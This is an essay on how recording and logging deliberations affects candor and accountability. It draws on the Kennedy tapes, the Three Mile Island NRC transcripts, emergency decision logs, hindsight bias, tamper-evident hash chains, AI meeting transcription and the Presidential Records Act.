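The president knew he was being recorded and could have performed for the microphones, but Naftali and Zelikow find no sign that he did. He said things that would have hurt him badly if they had come out. For instance, he wondered whether he had helped to cause the crisis by declaring that the United States would not accept missiles in Cuba: "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Zelikow has spent years editing the recordings and has an interest in their reliability, but this example supports his conclusion.

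The editors also point out that Kennedy had no reason to think anyone would hear the tapes unless he allowed it. Presidents then owned their records, and the editors think he wanted the tapes for a memoir. In terms of the earlier inequality, he expected almost no harm from release. His behavior suggests that people can be frank on a record they expect to control, although he lost that control when he died a year later.

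Robert Kennedy's recorded remarks have ruined the reputation his book gave him, which suggests that he wasn't speaking for posterity, even if he knew about the microphones. This isn't conclusive, because nobody knew in October 1962 how the crisis would end, and tough talk may have seemed safer to leave on the record.

Robert Kennedy was certainly careful about records that he knew existed. On 29 October the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave him a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the missile trade. Kennedy consulted the president and handed it back. According to Stern's account in History News Network, he told Dobrynin that such letters can surface years later and that this one could do "irreparable harm to my political career". Few cases in the historical record show career concerns as clearly. Kennedy was still willing to make the deal and talk about it, but fear for his career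 stopped him from keeping written proof. His words survive because Dobrynin reported them to Moscow.

### The end of presidential taping

Secret recording avoids a chilling effect only until somebody discovers it. Every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon recorded at least some conversations. Nixon's system was the most thorough, because in several rooms it started automatically when anyone spoke. In July 1973 Alexander Butterfield, a former aide, revealed the system to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate scandal, and the White House shut it down within days.

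The discovery also exposed President Kennedy's system. Edward Kennedy, by then the family member chiefly responsible for his brother's papers, sat on a Senate committee that was seeking Nixon's tapes. As rumors spread, he and the family quickly confirmed that President Kennedy had made secret recordings too.

Nixon resigned in August 1974, shortly after the Supreme Court ordered him to surrender some of his tapes. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, later presidents no longer own their official records. A president who secretly taped meetings today, as Kennedy did, would be making a record that the government owned and a prosecutor could demand. No president since Nixon is known to have routinely taped his meetings in secret. The White House Situation Room recorded some of Ronald Reagan's calls with foreign leaders. Bill Clinton discussed his presidency in dozens of private sessions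 with the historian Taylor Branch and kept the tapes himself, but they record his recollections, so they are closer to a memoir than to the ExComm tapes.

Investigators have since had to work without recordings. George W. Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, both said that Bush authorized the military by telephone to shoot down hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks found no documentary evidence of the call, but noted that the surviving records were incomplete. A recording of the line would have shown whether and when he gave the order.

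Secret taping therefore did little harm to the discussions of 1962, as far as anyone can tell. Its discovery in 1973 did more harm, because it discouraged later presidents from making such a record at all.

### The recorders at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC had much less choice about recording. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires federal agencies run by a board or commission to hold their meetings in public unless an exemption applies. If they close a meeting, they must normally make a full transcript or recording and release whatever the exemptions don't cover. For a few subjects, such as litigation, they may keep minutes instead. In October 1979, for example, the NRC had no transcript of a meeting about legal aspects of the Three Mile Island cleanup and offered Congress minutes, according to a catalogue entry (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024).

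The accident began early on 28 March 1979. Two days later the commissioners went into what they called a "continuous" session. They counted as being in a meeting whenever a quorum, three of the five, was together. According to a note at the front of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC/Response Center Discussion* (1979), the transcript for 31 March, they relied on several portable tape recorders because they spent much of the time away from their usual conference room, which had built-in ones, and typists then combined the tapes.

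The transcript is patchy. People came and went, talked over each other and took telephone calls, and it has only one side of many of the calls. According to the note, the commissioners may have discussed some matters while nothing was recording. Still, they recorded most of an emergency with equipment that anyone could buy in a shop. Japan's nuclear headquarters in 2011 had far better technology available but kept neither a recording nor minutes.

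### The evacuation debate of 30 March

The argument about evacuation started with a coincidence. On the morning of 30 March, senior staff at the NRC's response center in Bethesda, Maryland, heard that tanks holding radioactive gas at Three Mile Island were full. They asked a colleague what dose a release would give to people outside. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, he calculated 1,200 millirems an hour at ground level. Almost at that moment, somebody reported that instruments at the plant had measured the same rate.

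The two figures were unrelated. Walker explains in *Three Mile Island* (2004) that the reading came from above the plant's stack, not from where people lived. The staff did not check with their colleagues at the site. At about 9:15 an official, Harold Collins, telephoned Pennsylvania's emergency agency and recommended evacuating people up to ten miles downwind. State radiation experts, who knew that levels outside the plant were low, were furious.

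The commissioners met in Washington at about 9:30, with the response center on a speakerphone. Harold Denton, one of the senior staff in Bethesda, told them what the staff had advised but could tell them little about the plant. He said people who went there "fall into a morass" and nobody seemed to hear from them again. The commissioners did not know how long the release had lasted or how much radiation had reached the public. For a while, at least two of them thought Collins was at the site or in a regional office, when he was in the same building as Denton.

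The governor, Richard Thornburgh, wanted a clear recommendation. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, said, "We are operating almost totally in the blind." He described the governor's information as ambiguous and his own as "non-existent", and said they were like "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

When the two men spoke a little later, Hendrie was just as open. Thornburgh asked whether Collins had been right to recommend an evacuation, and Hendrie said he didn't know. He suggested asking people within five miles to the northeast to stay indoors, which in effect overruled his staff. As they talked, the NRC heard that radiation outside the plant was 20 to 25 millirems an hour and falling, while the state's figure was 1.5.

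Another commissioner, Peter Bradford, then asked his colleagues what they would do if a friend with a pregnant wife and small children lived near the plant. They agreed informally that pregnant women and small children should leave if they reasonably could. Hendrie told Thornburgh that he would get his own family out in that situation, "because we don't know what is going to happen". At 12:30 the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 3,500 of them did. Some 144,000 people within 15 miles left during the crisis.

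Minutes after the announcement, Roger Mattson, one of the NRC's reactor experts, told the commissioners that they should be moving people. He said the core had suffered damage of a kind that nobody had analyzed, and a bubble of hydrogen was making it harder to cool. "I don't know what we are protecting at this point," he told them. The commissioners decided to wait for Denton, who was on his way to the plant. Mattson was being recorded as he told his superiors that they were making a dangerous mistake, which is the sort of remark that people expect recording to discourage.

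### In the newspapers within two weeks

According to Walker, the commissioners knew about the recorders but did not expect the transcripts to become public soon. Congressional committees demanded them, the NRC handed them over, and the staff of Representative Morris Udall immediately gave them to reporters. Newspapers were writing about the transcripts by 13 April, two weeks after the evacuation debate.

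Hendrie's most quotable remarks were received worst. The National Federation of the Blind accused him of "gross insensitivity" for the remark about blind men, and he apologized publicly. On 31 March, after a difficult press conference, he had said, "Which amendment guarantees freedom of the press? I'm against it." He was plainly joking, but the head of a newspaper publishers' association sent him a copy of the First Amendment and demanded an explanation. More than a year later, a magazine was still using the line to attract subscribers.

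Senators called the transcripts alarming, and one complained of an "insidious attempt" to withhold information. Many reports treated the commissioners' work on press releases as a plot to deceive the public. Walker thinks this was a caricature of people trying to say what they knew without feeding rumors. He was the NRC's own historian and may have been inclined to sympathize, but he could test the accusation against the transcripts. They hurt the commissioners at first, but were the best evidence in their defense 25 years later.

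Others soon learned that asking for secrecy gave little protection. At a closed meeting on 5 April, Hendrie asked everyone to keep an electricity company's offer "in absolute confidence". The company would run one of its own reactors in conditions like those at Three Mile Island, to collect data that would help to cool the damaged one. Bradford pointed out how this might sound to the public if someone described it carelessly, and the others laughed.

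Twelve days later the NRC's top lawyer recommended publishing the exchange unless the company objected. Bickwit (1979), in *TMI-2 Transcripts*, argued that trying to withhold it would probably fail and would only draw attention to it. In the three days of transcripts he had reviewed, he wanted to protect only the discussion of particular people who might lead an investigation. This was sensible, since people are unlikely to give an honest opinion of a candidate who can read it the following week. But it meant that Hendrie's promise of confidence depended on a lawyer's later judgment.

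### How much the blunt talk proves

Hendrie knew he was being recorded. Walker quotes him saying that he shuddered to think what the machine was recording. Later he said that the recording should not inhibit them, because "it gets awkward" if they had to "think about everything we say". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript for 31 March suggests that his colleagues also ignored the pressure to be careful. They swore and joked about the accident, and Hendrie said that he felt "an inadequacy in almost any statement I make".

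They also did useful work in the same tone. John Ahearne, another commissioner, suggested warning the operators of similar reactors about mistakes to avoid, though he admitted that nobody yet knew what the problems were. Within minutes Hendrie telephoned the staff and asked them to draft something.

Admitting ignorance was the kind of candor that suffered most in the Zurich experiment, where many students who were being watched hid that they were guessing. Yet Hendrie said openly that he had no information, presumably because he had to advise a governor about a possible disaster within the hour and bluffing could have killed people. This supports the earlier argument that advisers in a severe emergency may care too much about the outcome to worry about their reputations.

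However, the commissioners did not expect early publication. Their frankness is evidence that people can talk openly in front of a recorder when they think release is some way off. We can infer little from it about how they would have talked if they had known reporters would have the transcripts in two weeks.

There is also no way to know what the commissioners left unsaid. Two commissioners talking alone did not make a quorum, so the Sunshine Act did not apply to them, and the most sensitive exchanges may have happened in such conversations. Nothing in the published accounts of the NRC's discussions is as damaging as Robert Kennedy's idea of staging a pretext for war. Perhaps the commissioners never thought of anything so bad, or perhaps they didn't say it because they were being recorded. The two groups also faced different problems, since the commissioners did not have to discuss killing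 anyone or worry about what an enemy might learn.

A better test would compare the same commissioners before and after the middle of April, by which time they knew how quickly their words could reach the newspapers. The NRC went on transcribing closed meetings, so a researcher could count how often they asked questions, disagreed or admitted ignorance in each period, as Hansen and colleagues did for the Federal Reserve.

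### Inquiries and later practice

In March 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission resumed an inquiry into who had known what during the first day of the Three Mile Island accident. After a year, witnesses could no longer recall events precisely, so the investigators relied as far as they could on existing records.

The panel that President Carter appointed to investigate the accident also recorded its discussions. At a meeting on 29 September 1979, its chairman announced that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) would make a verbatim record and could release the transcript after reporting to the president. Members therefore knew before they started that they could argue over their findings without the argument becoming public while they were still working. The NRC's commissioners were recorded without any such assurance. The panel criticized the NRC severely,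 and in December Carter replaced Hendrie as NRC chairman. The NRC transcripts can't have helped him, but the agency's handling of the accident would probably have put his job at risk anyway.

Embarrassment had ended recording at the White House, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept recording, most likely because of the law. In 1984 someone requested the records of closed meetings about the other reactor at Three Mile Island. The request covered more than two years after the accident and several months of 1984. The NRC found 11 transcripts and three sets of minutes. It released two of the transcripts with large portions withheld, because publishing them could have interfered with possible enforcement action.

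But how much a law on meetings covers depends on what counts as a meeting. In 1985 the NRC adopted a narrower definition that let commissioners hold informal, preliminary discussions without public notice or a transcript. It announced in 1999 that it would start using the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it the following year.

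## Decision logs kept during the emergency

A decision log would have recorded Joseph Hendrie's advice to the governor of Pennsylvania in one entry, with the time, the conflicting radiation readings, the options and his reasons, but not his remark about blind men.

A log falls between minutes written afterwards and a full recording. It keeps the reasons and the timing, but not every half-formed remark. An adviser can suggest something foolish and withdraw it two minutes later without leaving a trace, so a log should be less likely than a recording to deter people from backing down, as being watched deterred the voters in Zurich. However, readers have to trust the log-keeper's judgment about what mattered.

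### A complete entry

A good entry records the decision, the reasons for it, how reliable the information was, what advice the group heard for and against it, and when to review it. This example entry is for an invented flood.

| Field | Entry 14 |
|---|---|
| Time | Decision at 20:10; entry written at 20:14. |
| Information and its reliability | River at 4.1 m at 20:00, rising 0.2 m an hour (automatic gauge, checked by eye: reliable). Flood wall 5.0 m high (recent survey: reliable). At this rate, water tops the wall at about 00:30. Water seeping through the east end of the wall (one caller: unconfirmed). Forecaster puts the chance of flooding tonight at 30%, because the rain may ease. |
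| Options | (a) Evacuate all 1,200 residents now. (b) Evacuate the care home now and warn everyone else. (c) Wait for the 21:00 forecast. |
| Advice for | Fire commander: choose (a), because clearing the area takes three hours. |
| Advice against | Health lead: choose (c), because a night move could kill some of the frailest care home residents. |
| Decision | (a), starting at 20:15, with ambulances for the care home. |
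| Decided by | A. Walsh, incident commander. Log-keeper: D. Byrne. |
| Reasons | To finish by 00:30 we must start by 21:30. Waiting for the forecast leaves half an hour to spare, and the wall may fail early if the seepage is real. |
| Look again | At 21:00 with the new forecast, or as soon as an engineer has inspected the wall. |

The notes on reliability matter most if things go wrong. If the wall collapses at 22:00 with people still in their homes, a reader would assume the commander had known about the leak if the log did not call it "unconfirmed". If the river peaks at 4.6 m, 1,200 people will have spent the night in a school hall unnecessarily, and the 30% estimate will be the commander's best answer to their complaints. The last field gives whoever takes over at 21:00 a definite task.

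Britain's police, fire and ambulance services have a similar form, the *Joint Decision Log* (2016) from JESIP, the program that writes their shared doctrine. It takes commanders through what they know, the risks, the relevant policies, the options, the decision and its rationale, and a timed review. It also prompts them to check that they all understand the situation and the terminology the same way. Unfortunately, it has no separate field for rejected advice, which is often what an inquiry most wants to find.

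### Who keeps the log

British emergency services often give a senior commander a trained log-keeper, or "loggist", who has no other job during the incident. The commander remains responsible for the log's content. According to JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022), commanders who make a decision together are responsible for recording it in a joint log. They should make the entry at the first reasonable opportunity and explain any delay of more than a few minutes.

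The other rules make it harder to doctor the log later. Log-keepers write in ink or electronically. They draw a single line through a mistake and initial it, so the original words stay legible. They also draw lines through blank space so that no one can add text there later.

JESIP tells log-keepers to record all questions and answers, and even non-verbal communication. Nobody could do that by hand in a busy room, and a record that complete would be a transcript, including half-formed remarks, which would defeat the purpose of a log. A group worried about candor should drop this rule and keep the rest of the guidance.

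A separate log-keeper helps because the people making the decisions have the least time to write. A good log-keeper also interrupts to ask whether the group has just decided something, which sometimes reveals that people disagree about the answer. Japan's nuclear headquarters had no separate log-keeper in 2011.

The American equivalent records less. Emergency services in the United States organize large responses under the Incident Command System, whose standard activity log is form ICS 214. *ICS-214*, from the federal disaster agency FEMA, explains that people at any level of the response can keep one. They note important events and communications for a later review of the incident, and the form can also support claims for reimbursement. In the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's copy, *Activity Log (ICS214)*, the log itself has two columns, one for the date and time and one for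 "notable activities". The flood commander could satisfy the form by writing only "20:15, evacuation began".

The form is better at preserving separate accounts, because crews and their supervisors can each keep a log and an investigator can compare their versions of the same hour. According to YARA's *ICS 214 Activity Log*, which reproduces the instructions, all completed originals go to a Documentation Unit. A commander who wanted to change the story would therefore have to alter papers that other people had written and already handed in. But a body deciding whether to evacuate a town also needs somewhere to write its reasons.

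### Missing, late and altered accounts

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert in Manchester. At the time, the ambulance service allowed its commanders 72 hours to complete their logs, while the fire service wanted a log or, failing that, notes within 24 hours. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry, concluded in its *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Attack on Manchester Arena* (2022) that 72 hours was too long for accuracy. He thought commanders should finish their logs within 24 hours unless they had a compelling reason not to, and ideally before handing over to the next commander.

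Some officers had written inaccurate notes of important telephone calls, and investigators found the mistakes only because the calls had been recorded. Saunders warned that "inaccurate notes can be worse than no notes", because readers presume they are right. Senior fire officers had also made unrecorded calls on mobile phones. They later disagreed about what they had said in many of those calls, and Saunders had to resolve the disagreements he could before working out what had gone wrong.

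Lord Kerslake's review reported in 2018 that a fire control operator had opened the action plan for a bomb and followed its first instruction, which was to call a specialist liaison officer. Witness statements to the later inquiry repeated this. Shortly before the hearings began in 2020, the control room established that nobody had opened the plan, and that the decision to call the officer had not relied on any plan. The mistake had lasted more than three years, and one line in a log that night could have prevented it. It mattered because a bad plan needs rewriting, while staff who don't consult the plan need training.

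The police had a worse misunderstanding about Operation Plato, the code name for the response to a marauding terrorist attack. Inspector Dale Sexton, the force duty officer, had declared it without telling the other emergency services. More than nine months later, the chief constable assured Kerslake by letter that relevant partners had known about the declaration. The police corrected this on the next working day, but Saunders thought senior officers should have spotted the error at once. Sexton did not make his first witness statement until December 2019, two and a half years after the attack.

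Sexton had carried a Dictaphone, and Saunders found his recording and another officer's invaluable because he could hear how busy the two men were and how much stress they were under. He recommended giving every commander some means of recording. But people under pressure rarely explain themselves aloud, and he did not want recordings to replace notes completely because a recording doesn't always reveal why someone made a decision.

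Saunders found no evidence that using a Dictaphone would make anyone perform worse, and he suggested that it might make them more deliberate. This is mildly encouraging but weak evidence about candor, because commanders giving orders are in a different position from advisers offering guesses that may look foolish.

Altered accounts do more damage than late ones. After 97 football supporters were fatally injured in a crush at Hillsborough stadium in 1989, South Yorkshire Police had officers write their recollections on plain paper instead of in their pocket notebooks. An independent panel compared versions of the statements and reported in 2012 that 164 had been substantially changed. In 116 of them, the changes removed or altered comments unfavorable to the police. The panel could prove this because the originals had survived. Bound, numbered notebooks are a good safeguard because an officer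 can't replace a page unnoticed.

### What hindsight does to memory and to blame

Even honest people can't reliably remember what they used to think. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes the study that began research on this. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. Some who had thought Nixon was unlikely to meet Chairman Mao remembered thinking it was likely.

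Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means, roughly, that a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more foreseeable than about 65% of people who don't. In a more recent experiment, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, about 400 people tried to remember how confident they had been before a task. Their memories had shifted 0.36 standard deviations toward how well they had actually done, and training did not reduce the shift.

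The effect does not appear in every study. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a catalogue page on replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's well-known 1975 experiment. One, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60, but the other two failed. The large body of studies still makes it likely that a commander's memory of an emergency will change over time, though nobody can say by how much in a particular case.

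A log entry made during an emergency records what the commander knew at the time. It is less certain to protect the commander from blame, because readers know how the emergency turned out. The best evidence on this comes from *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), a study of how 76 Stanford students judged a city's precautions against a flood.

The city had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to employ an operator through the winter, who could raise it if ice or debris began to dam the river. One group of students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood. The others heard almost identical evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. All of them had to apply a rule that American courts use to define negligence. A precaution is worth taking if

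B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss the accident would cause. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the city needed an operator if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. The students had to estimate that chance.

Of the students who didn't know about the flood, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of those who did know held the city responsible for not hiring one. In half of the trials, the judge warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine how events could have gone differently. These instructions made no real difference, as 56.0% of the students who heard them found against the city, compared with 57.7% of those who didn't.

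The experiment was small, and the students reached their verdicts alone, unlike a jury. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame someone. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects a log to clear them. Most of the students at the trial condemned the city even though they had a good account of what it had known, having seen the same documents and heard nearly the same witnesses as the students at the planning meeting.

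A log might counter hindsight bias better than the evidence in that experiment did, because it can include the estimate the decision-maker relied on. The students had to supply the probability themselves, which left plenty of room for hindsight to influence it. A reader of the flood entry would start from the forecaster's 30%. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the successful attempts to reduce hindsight bias made people write down reasons why things could have turned out otherwise, instead of just telling them to imagine it. A list of rejected options, with the arguments for them, gives a reader some of those reasons. Judges or journalists might still ignore them, but an experiment like the one at Stanford could easily test this.

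### Naming the people who disagreed

The health lead in the flood example argued against the evacuation. The log-keeper could write down her name, her role, or only that someone had objected.

Recording the name of an adviser who objects is the most useful option for later investigators, because they can ask her what she meant and, over several emergencies, learn whose warnings tend to be right. But it also gives her the most reason to stay quiet. The Zurich experiment suggests that a published list of names can do harm even if the log leaves out the argument. Recording names can also encourage advisers to object only to protect themselves, since someone who objects to everything will eventually be on record as right.

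Writing "health lead" instead of the adviser's name keeps the information readers need most, which is the kind of expertise behind the objection. An objection to moving frail patients means more from a doctor than from a transport manager. But using the role protects the adviser less than it seems to, because her colleagues already know who she is and a reporter with a staff list can find out in minutes. It mainly keeps her out of searches for her name and makes it a little less likely that a newspaper will build a story around her.

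Omitting dissenters' names offers the most protection, but people tend to overlook that when a log records only that "one member disagreed", everyone who was in the room can later claim to have been that member. South Korea's ministers had much the same problem after martial law. Omitting names also makes it harder for investigators to establish who said what, as with Japan's unattributed meltdown warning.

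Most emergency groups should probably write the role and the reason in the working log and keep the names on a separate list that is released later. Dissenters should be able to check the wording before the entry is final and have their names included if they want. Nobody seems to have tested these options against each other, so this is a judgment based on related evidence.

### Making changes detectable

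The British rule about ruling through blank space has a digital counterpart. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same one. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, the entries form a chain:

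hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is the hash function. Continuing the flood log, with invented codes of four characters where real ones often have 64, three entries might look like this:

| Entry | Shortened text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20:14. Evacuate. Chance of flooding 30%. | 5c1e | 91d7 |
| 15 | 21:06. Rain easing. Continue evacuation. | 91d7 | e20b |
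| 16 | 21:42. Engineer finds no seepage. Continue. | e20b | 4fa8 |

Suppose the river never tops the wall, and the next morning someone changes the 30% in entry 14 to 60% because it would look better. The hash of entry 14 changes, say to b36c, and no longer matches the 91d7 recorded in entry 15. To hide this, the forger has to replace the hash recorded in entry 15, which changes entry 15's own hash, and then do the same in entry 16 and every later entry. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, so a chain that only the group holds is very weak evidence that the log wasn't altered.

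The group therefore needs a trusted outsider. At 21:43 the log-keeper sends the latest hash, 4fa8 from entry 16, to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the time and returns the result. The forged chain ends in a different hash, and the forger can't get that hash signed with the previous evening's date. The one timestamp also protects all the earlier entries, because the hash of entry 16 depends on them. The service receives only the hash, so the log can stay secret, whether in a safe or under encryption that delays reading.

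The group could still rewrite anything it had added since the last timestamp, so it should send a new hash every few minutes. It could also keep two logs, have both timestamped and later produce the more flattering one. To prevent that, the outsider should keep a numbered list of every hash the group submits, and investigators should ask for a log that accounts for all of them.

A timestamped chain proves that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true or complete. A log-keeper can falsely write at 21:42 that the commander received a warning at 19:00, and the system will preserve that entry. The chain also won't contain a conversation that nobody wrote down. But it would have stopped President Yoon's circle from inserting their backdated proclamation earlier in the record.

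### Automatic transcription

Governments have begun to use software that transcribes meetings and drafts minutes. British civil servants can upload a recording to a tool called Minute, which produces a transcript and a structured summary for them to correct, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Privacy notice*. Computer Weekly's *Labour puts Humphrey AI to work for council admin* reports that officials used Minute in a meeting chaired by the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and that 25 local councils were testing it. The UK government says early tests saved officials about an hour of administration for every hour-long meeting. If so, lack of time is no longer a good reason for failing to take notes.

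Transcription accuracy is a bigger problem in an emergency than in a routine meeting. It is usually measured by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, gives a rate of 21.7% for a standard collection of real meeting recordings. At that rate, half an hour of talk at 150 words a minute would contain nearly 1,000 errors. The figure was meant to check audio quality, not to compare the best transcription tools, so a good product with good microphones may do much better. But people in those recordings talked over each other 24.5% of the time, and a crisis meeting is unlikely to be more orderly. Most errors are harmless, but losing the "not" from "do not evacuate" would be serious.

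Official guidance in 2026 reflects these doubts. The Western Australian Government's *Artificial intelligence and record keeping* (2026) warns that the tools lack a human note-taker's understanding of the organization and may make mistakes when several people speak. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (2026) requires staff to have a legitimate business reason to record, turn off automatic recording, tell people before they start recording and check every transcript. Staff also can't use the Microsoft Teams recorder for anything above a fairly low security classification, which would exclude many of the meetings where a record matters most.

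American states are similarly cautious. Indiana's *AI Transcription and Recording Best Practices* (2026) makes unanimous consent the default, so staff should not record if anyone objects. That is considerate in an ordinary meeting, but in an emergency it would let the person with the most to hide block the recording. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Governance Card* directs agencies to decide whether to record each meeting instead of recording by default, and notes that the public may be able to obtain the transcripts.

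US agencies may not have to keep everything the software produces. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that an AI summary is probably a federal record if staff circulate it or use it as the official account of the meeting. Notes that one person keeps only as a reminder are probably not. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August 2026. Agencies may also destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to make a later one. That seems to cover transcripts. If it does, an agency could delete the full text as soon as someone had approved the summary, much as the Bank of England used to erase its tapes, and nobody could then check the summary for mistakes.

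There is little good evidence on how these tools affect discussion. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes a study involving Read AI, which sells a notetaker, where junior staff spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings. Without a comparison with unrecorded meetings, this result can't show whether the notetaker changed anything, and Read AI has a commercial interest in it. *AutoMeet* (2025) surveyed people in automotive engineering, and most of the 41 who replied said they would accept being recorded if the company deleted the recording after producing the minutes. Their most common objection was the risk to confidential information. They were predicting their own behavior under a promise of deletion that an emergency body might not be able to keep.

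Other evidence suggests that people do adjust. The Star's *All those AI notetakers?* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Gifford, a corporate lawyer who removes notetakers from virtual meetings before they start. Transcripts preserve jokes and quickly corrected mistakes that a person writing minutes would leave out. In Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Bruce Schneier and Gadi Evron argue that people will also start phrasing their points so that the software includes them in the summary. They have not measured this, but it resembles the showing off that economists predicted people would do for human readers.

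The clearest admission that recording can make people say less comes from the information commissioner's office in the Australian state of Victoria, which oversees freedom of information there. According to iTnews' *OVIC sets limits on GenAI tool use in external meetings*, the office has told outsiders that if they run an AI tool in a sensitive meeting, its staff may choose to "participate at a high level only". The office was referring to other people's tools, whose output it can't control, so its staff might speak more freely in front of their own recorder.

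## Archives closed by law for a fixed time

A sealed archive preserves a full record of a meeting but keeps it from outsiders until the participants have little left to lose. The staff in Victoria who say less in front of other people's AI notetakers might talk normally if they trusted that the transcript would stay closed for twenty years.

The US Presidential Records Act of 1978 keeps White House papers closed for some years after a president leaves office and then opens them. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the act unconstitutional, partly because it might stop advisers from speaking frankly. In the lawsuit that followed, both sides had to explain how they think the delay affects candor.

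### Papers that presidents used to own

For most of American history, presidents owned their official papers and took them home. Peterson, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, a submission to the appeals court by seven former leaders and senior officials of the National Archives, describe the result as haphazard loss and destruction. Franklin Roosevelt began a better custom in 1939 by giving his papers to the government, and for the next few decades presidents donated theirs. These collections were also sealed, but under a deed of gift in which the donor set out who could read what.

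Richard Nixon's resignation in August 1974 showed the weakness of this custom. He wanted about 42 million pages and 880 tapes sent to his home in California. The government agreed to store them near his home and to destroy any tape he chose, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), the Justice Department opinion that started the current dispute. The government would destroy the rest of the tapes when he died or on 1 September 1984, whichever came first. The Watergate prosecutor still needed the material. Congress canceled the deal with a law that applied only to Nixon, and in 1978 it passed the Presidential Records Act for later presidents, starting with Ronald Reagan.

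### What the Act keeps and when it opens

Under the Act, the public owns the records, including electronic ones, that the president, the vice president and their staffs create or receive in their official work. A president must also make sure that his "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" are "adequately documented", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The Act does not require minutes of any particular meeting, and even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that the president has considerable discretion over what is adequate. A president could probably hold a crisis meeting without a note-taker and argue later that a one-page memo of the decision was enough.

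Purely private material, such as a journal or campaign papers, stays with its owner. The law therefore does not cover some of the frankest accounts, such as Bill Clinton's taped sessions with Taylor Branch.

The president also controls the records while in office and may destroy those he considers to have no further value. He must first get the written views of the Archivist, who runs the National Archives, and sometimes give Congress 60 days' notice. Neither can veto the destruction, although Congress might be able to stop it with a subpoena. The records are therefore least protected while the people with the most reason to hide them still control them. When the president leaves office, the Archivist takes custody of them.

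The public can generally request a U.S. president's records no later than five years after the president leaves office. Before leaving, the president can restrict some categories of records for up to 12 years. These categories include defense and foreign policy, appointments, trade secrets, private personnel information and, most importantly for candor, confidential requests for advice and the advice itself.

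Because both periods start when the presidency ends, the wait depends on when the adviser spoke:

| When the adviser spoke | Longest wait if unrestricted | Longest wait if restricted |
|---|---|---|
| First day of a two-term presidency | 13 years | 20 years |
| First day of a one-term presidency | 9 years | 16 years |
| Last day of any presidency | 5 years | 12 years |

Advice given in an emergency during a president's final weeks therefore gets the least protection. In the earlier invented example, one adviser would speak frankly only if his advice stayed closed for about 6.6 years, so unrestricted advice from a president's last year would open too soon for him. The younger adviser needed nearly 23 years, which is more than the Act gives anyone. In practice the wait is often longer than the table suggests, because archivists have to read the papers before releasing them.

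Once a restriction expires, the ordinary freedom of information law applies, except that the Archivist can't use the exemption that protects other agencies' internal deliberations. This makes the 12-year limit firmer than it first appears, though privilege and classification can still extend it.

Executive privilege is a president's constitutional claim to keep certain communications confidential. The Archivist must notify the former and current presidents before opening records. They have 60 days to respond, and either can extend this by up to 30 days. If the former president claims privilege and the current president supports the claim, the record stays closed unless the current president withdraws that support or a court orders its release. If the current president doesn't support the claim, the Archivist must release the record 90 days after receiving the claim, unless the former president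 persuades a court to block the release.

This first mattered in January 2001, when the 12-year restrictions on Reagan's papers expired. George W. Bush's lawyers held up about 68,000 pages for review, and that November Bush signed an order giving former presidents and their families more power to block releases. Barack Obama revoked the order in 2009.

A document that is still properly classified stays closed after the 12 years. Obama's 2009 executive order made 25 years the normal limit on classification, with exceptions that can run much longer. The records of a military emergency may stay closed long after its participants have retired.

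All these protections belong to presidents. A former president can lift a restriction early or use the papers for a memoir without the consent of the adviser who wrote them, so an adviser who relies on the seal depends on the president's discretion.

### The Supreme Court's answer in 1977

Nixon sued to overturn the law that had taken his papers. The Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2 in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, and its reasoning remains the main legal answer to the candor objection.

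The Court's answer depended partly on who would read the papers. It was ruling only on whether the government could take custody of them and have archivists sort through them. The archivists belonged to the executive branch, and privilege could still block any release to the public. The Court thought this arrangement much less intrusive than giving the papers to Congress or an outside agency.

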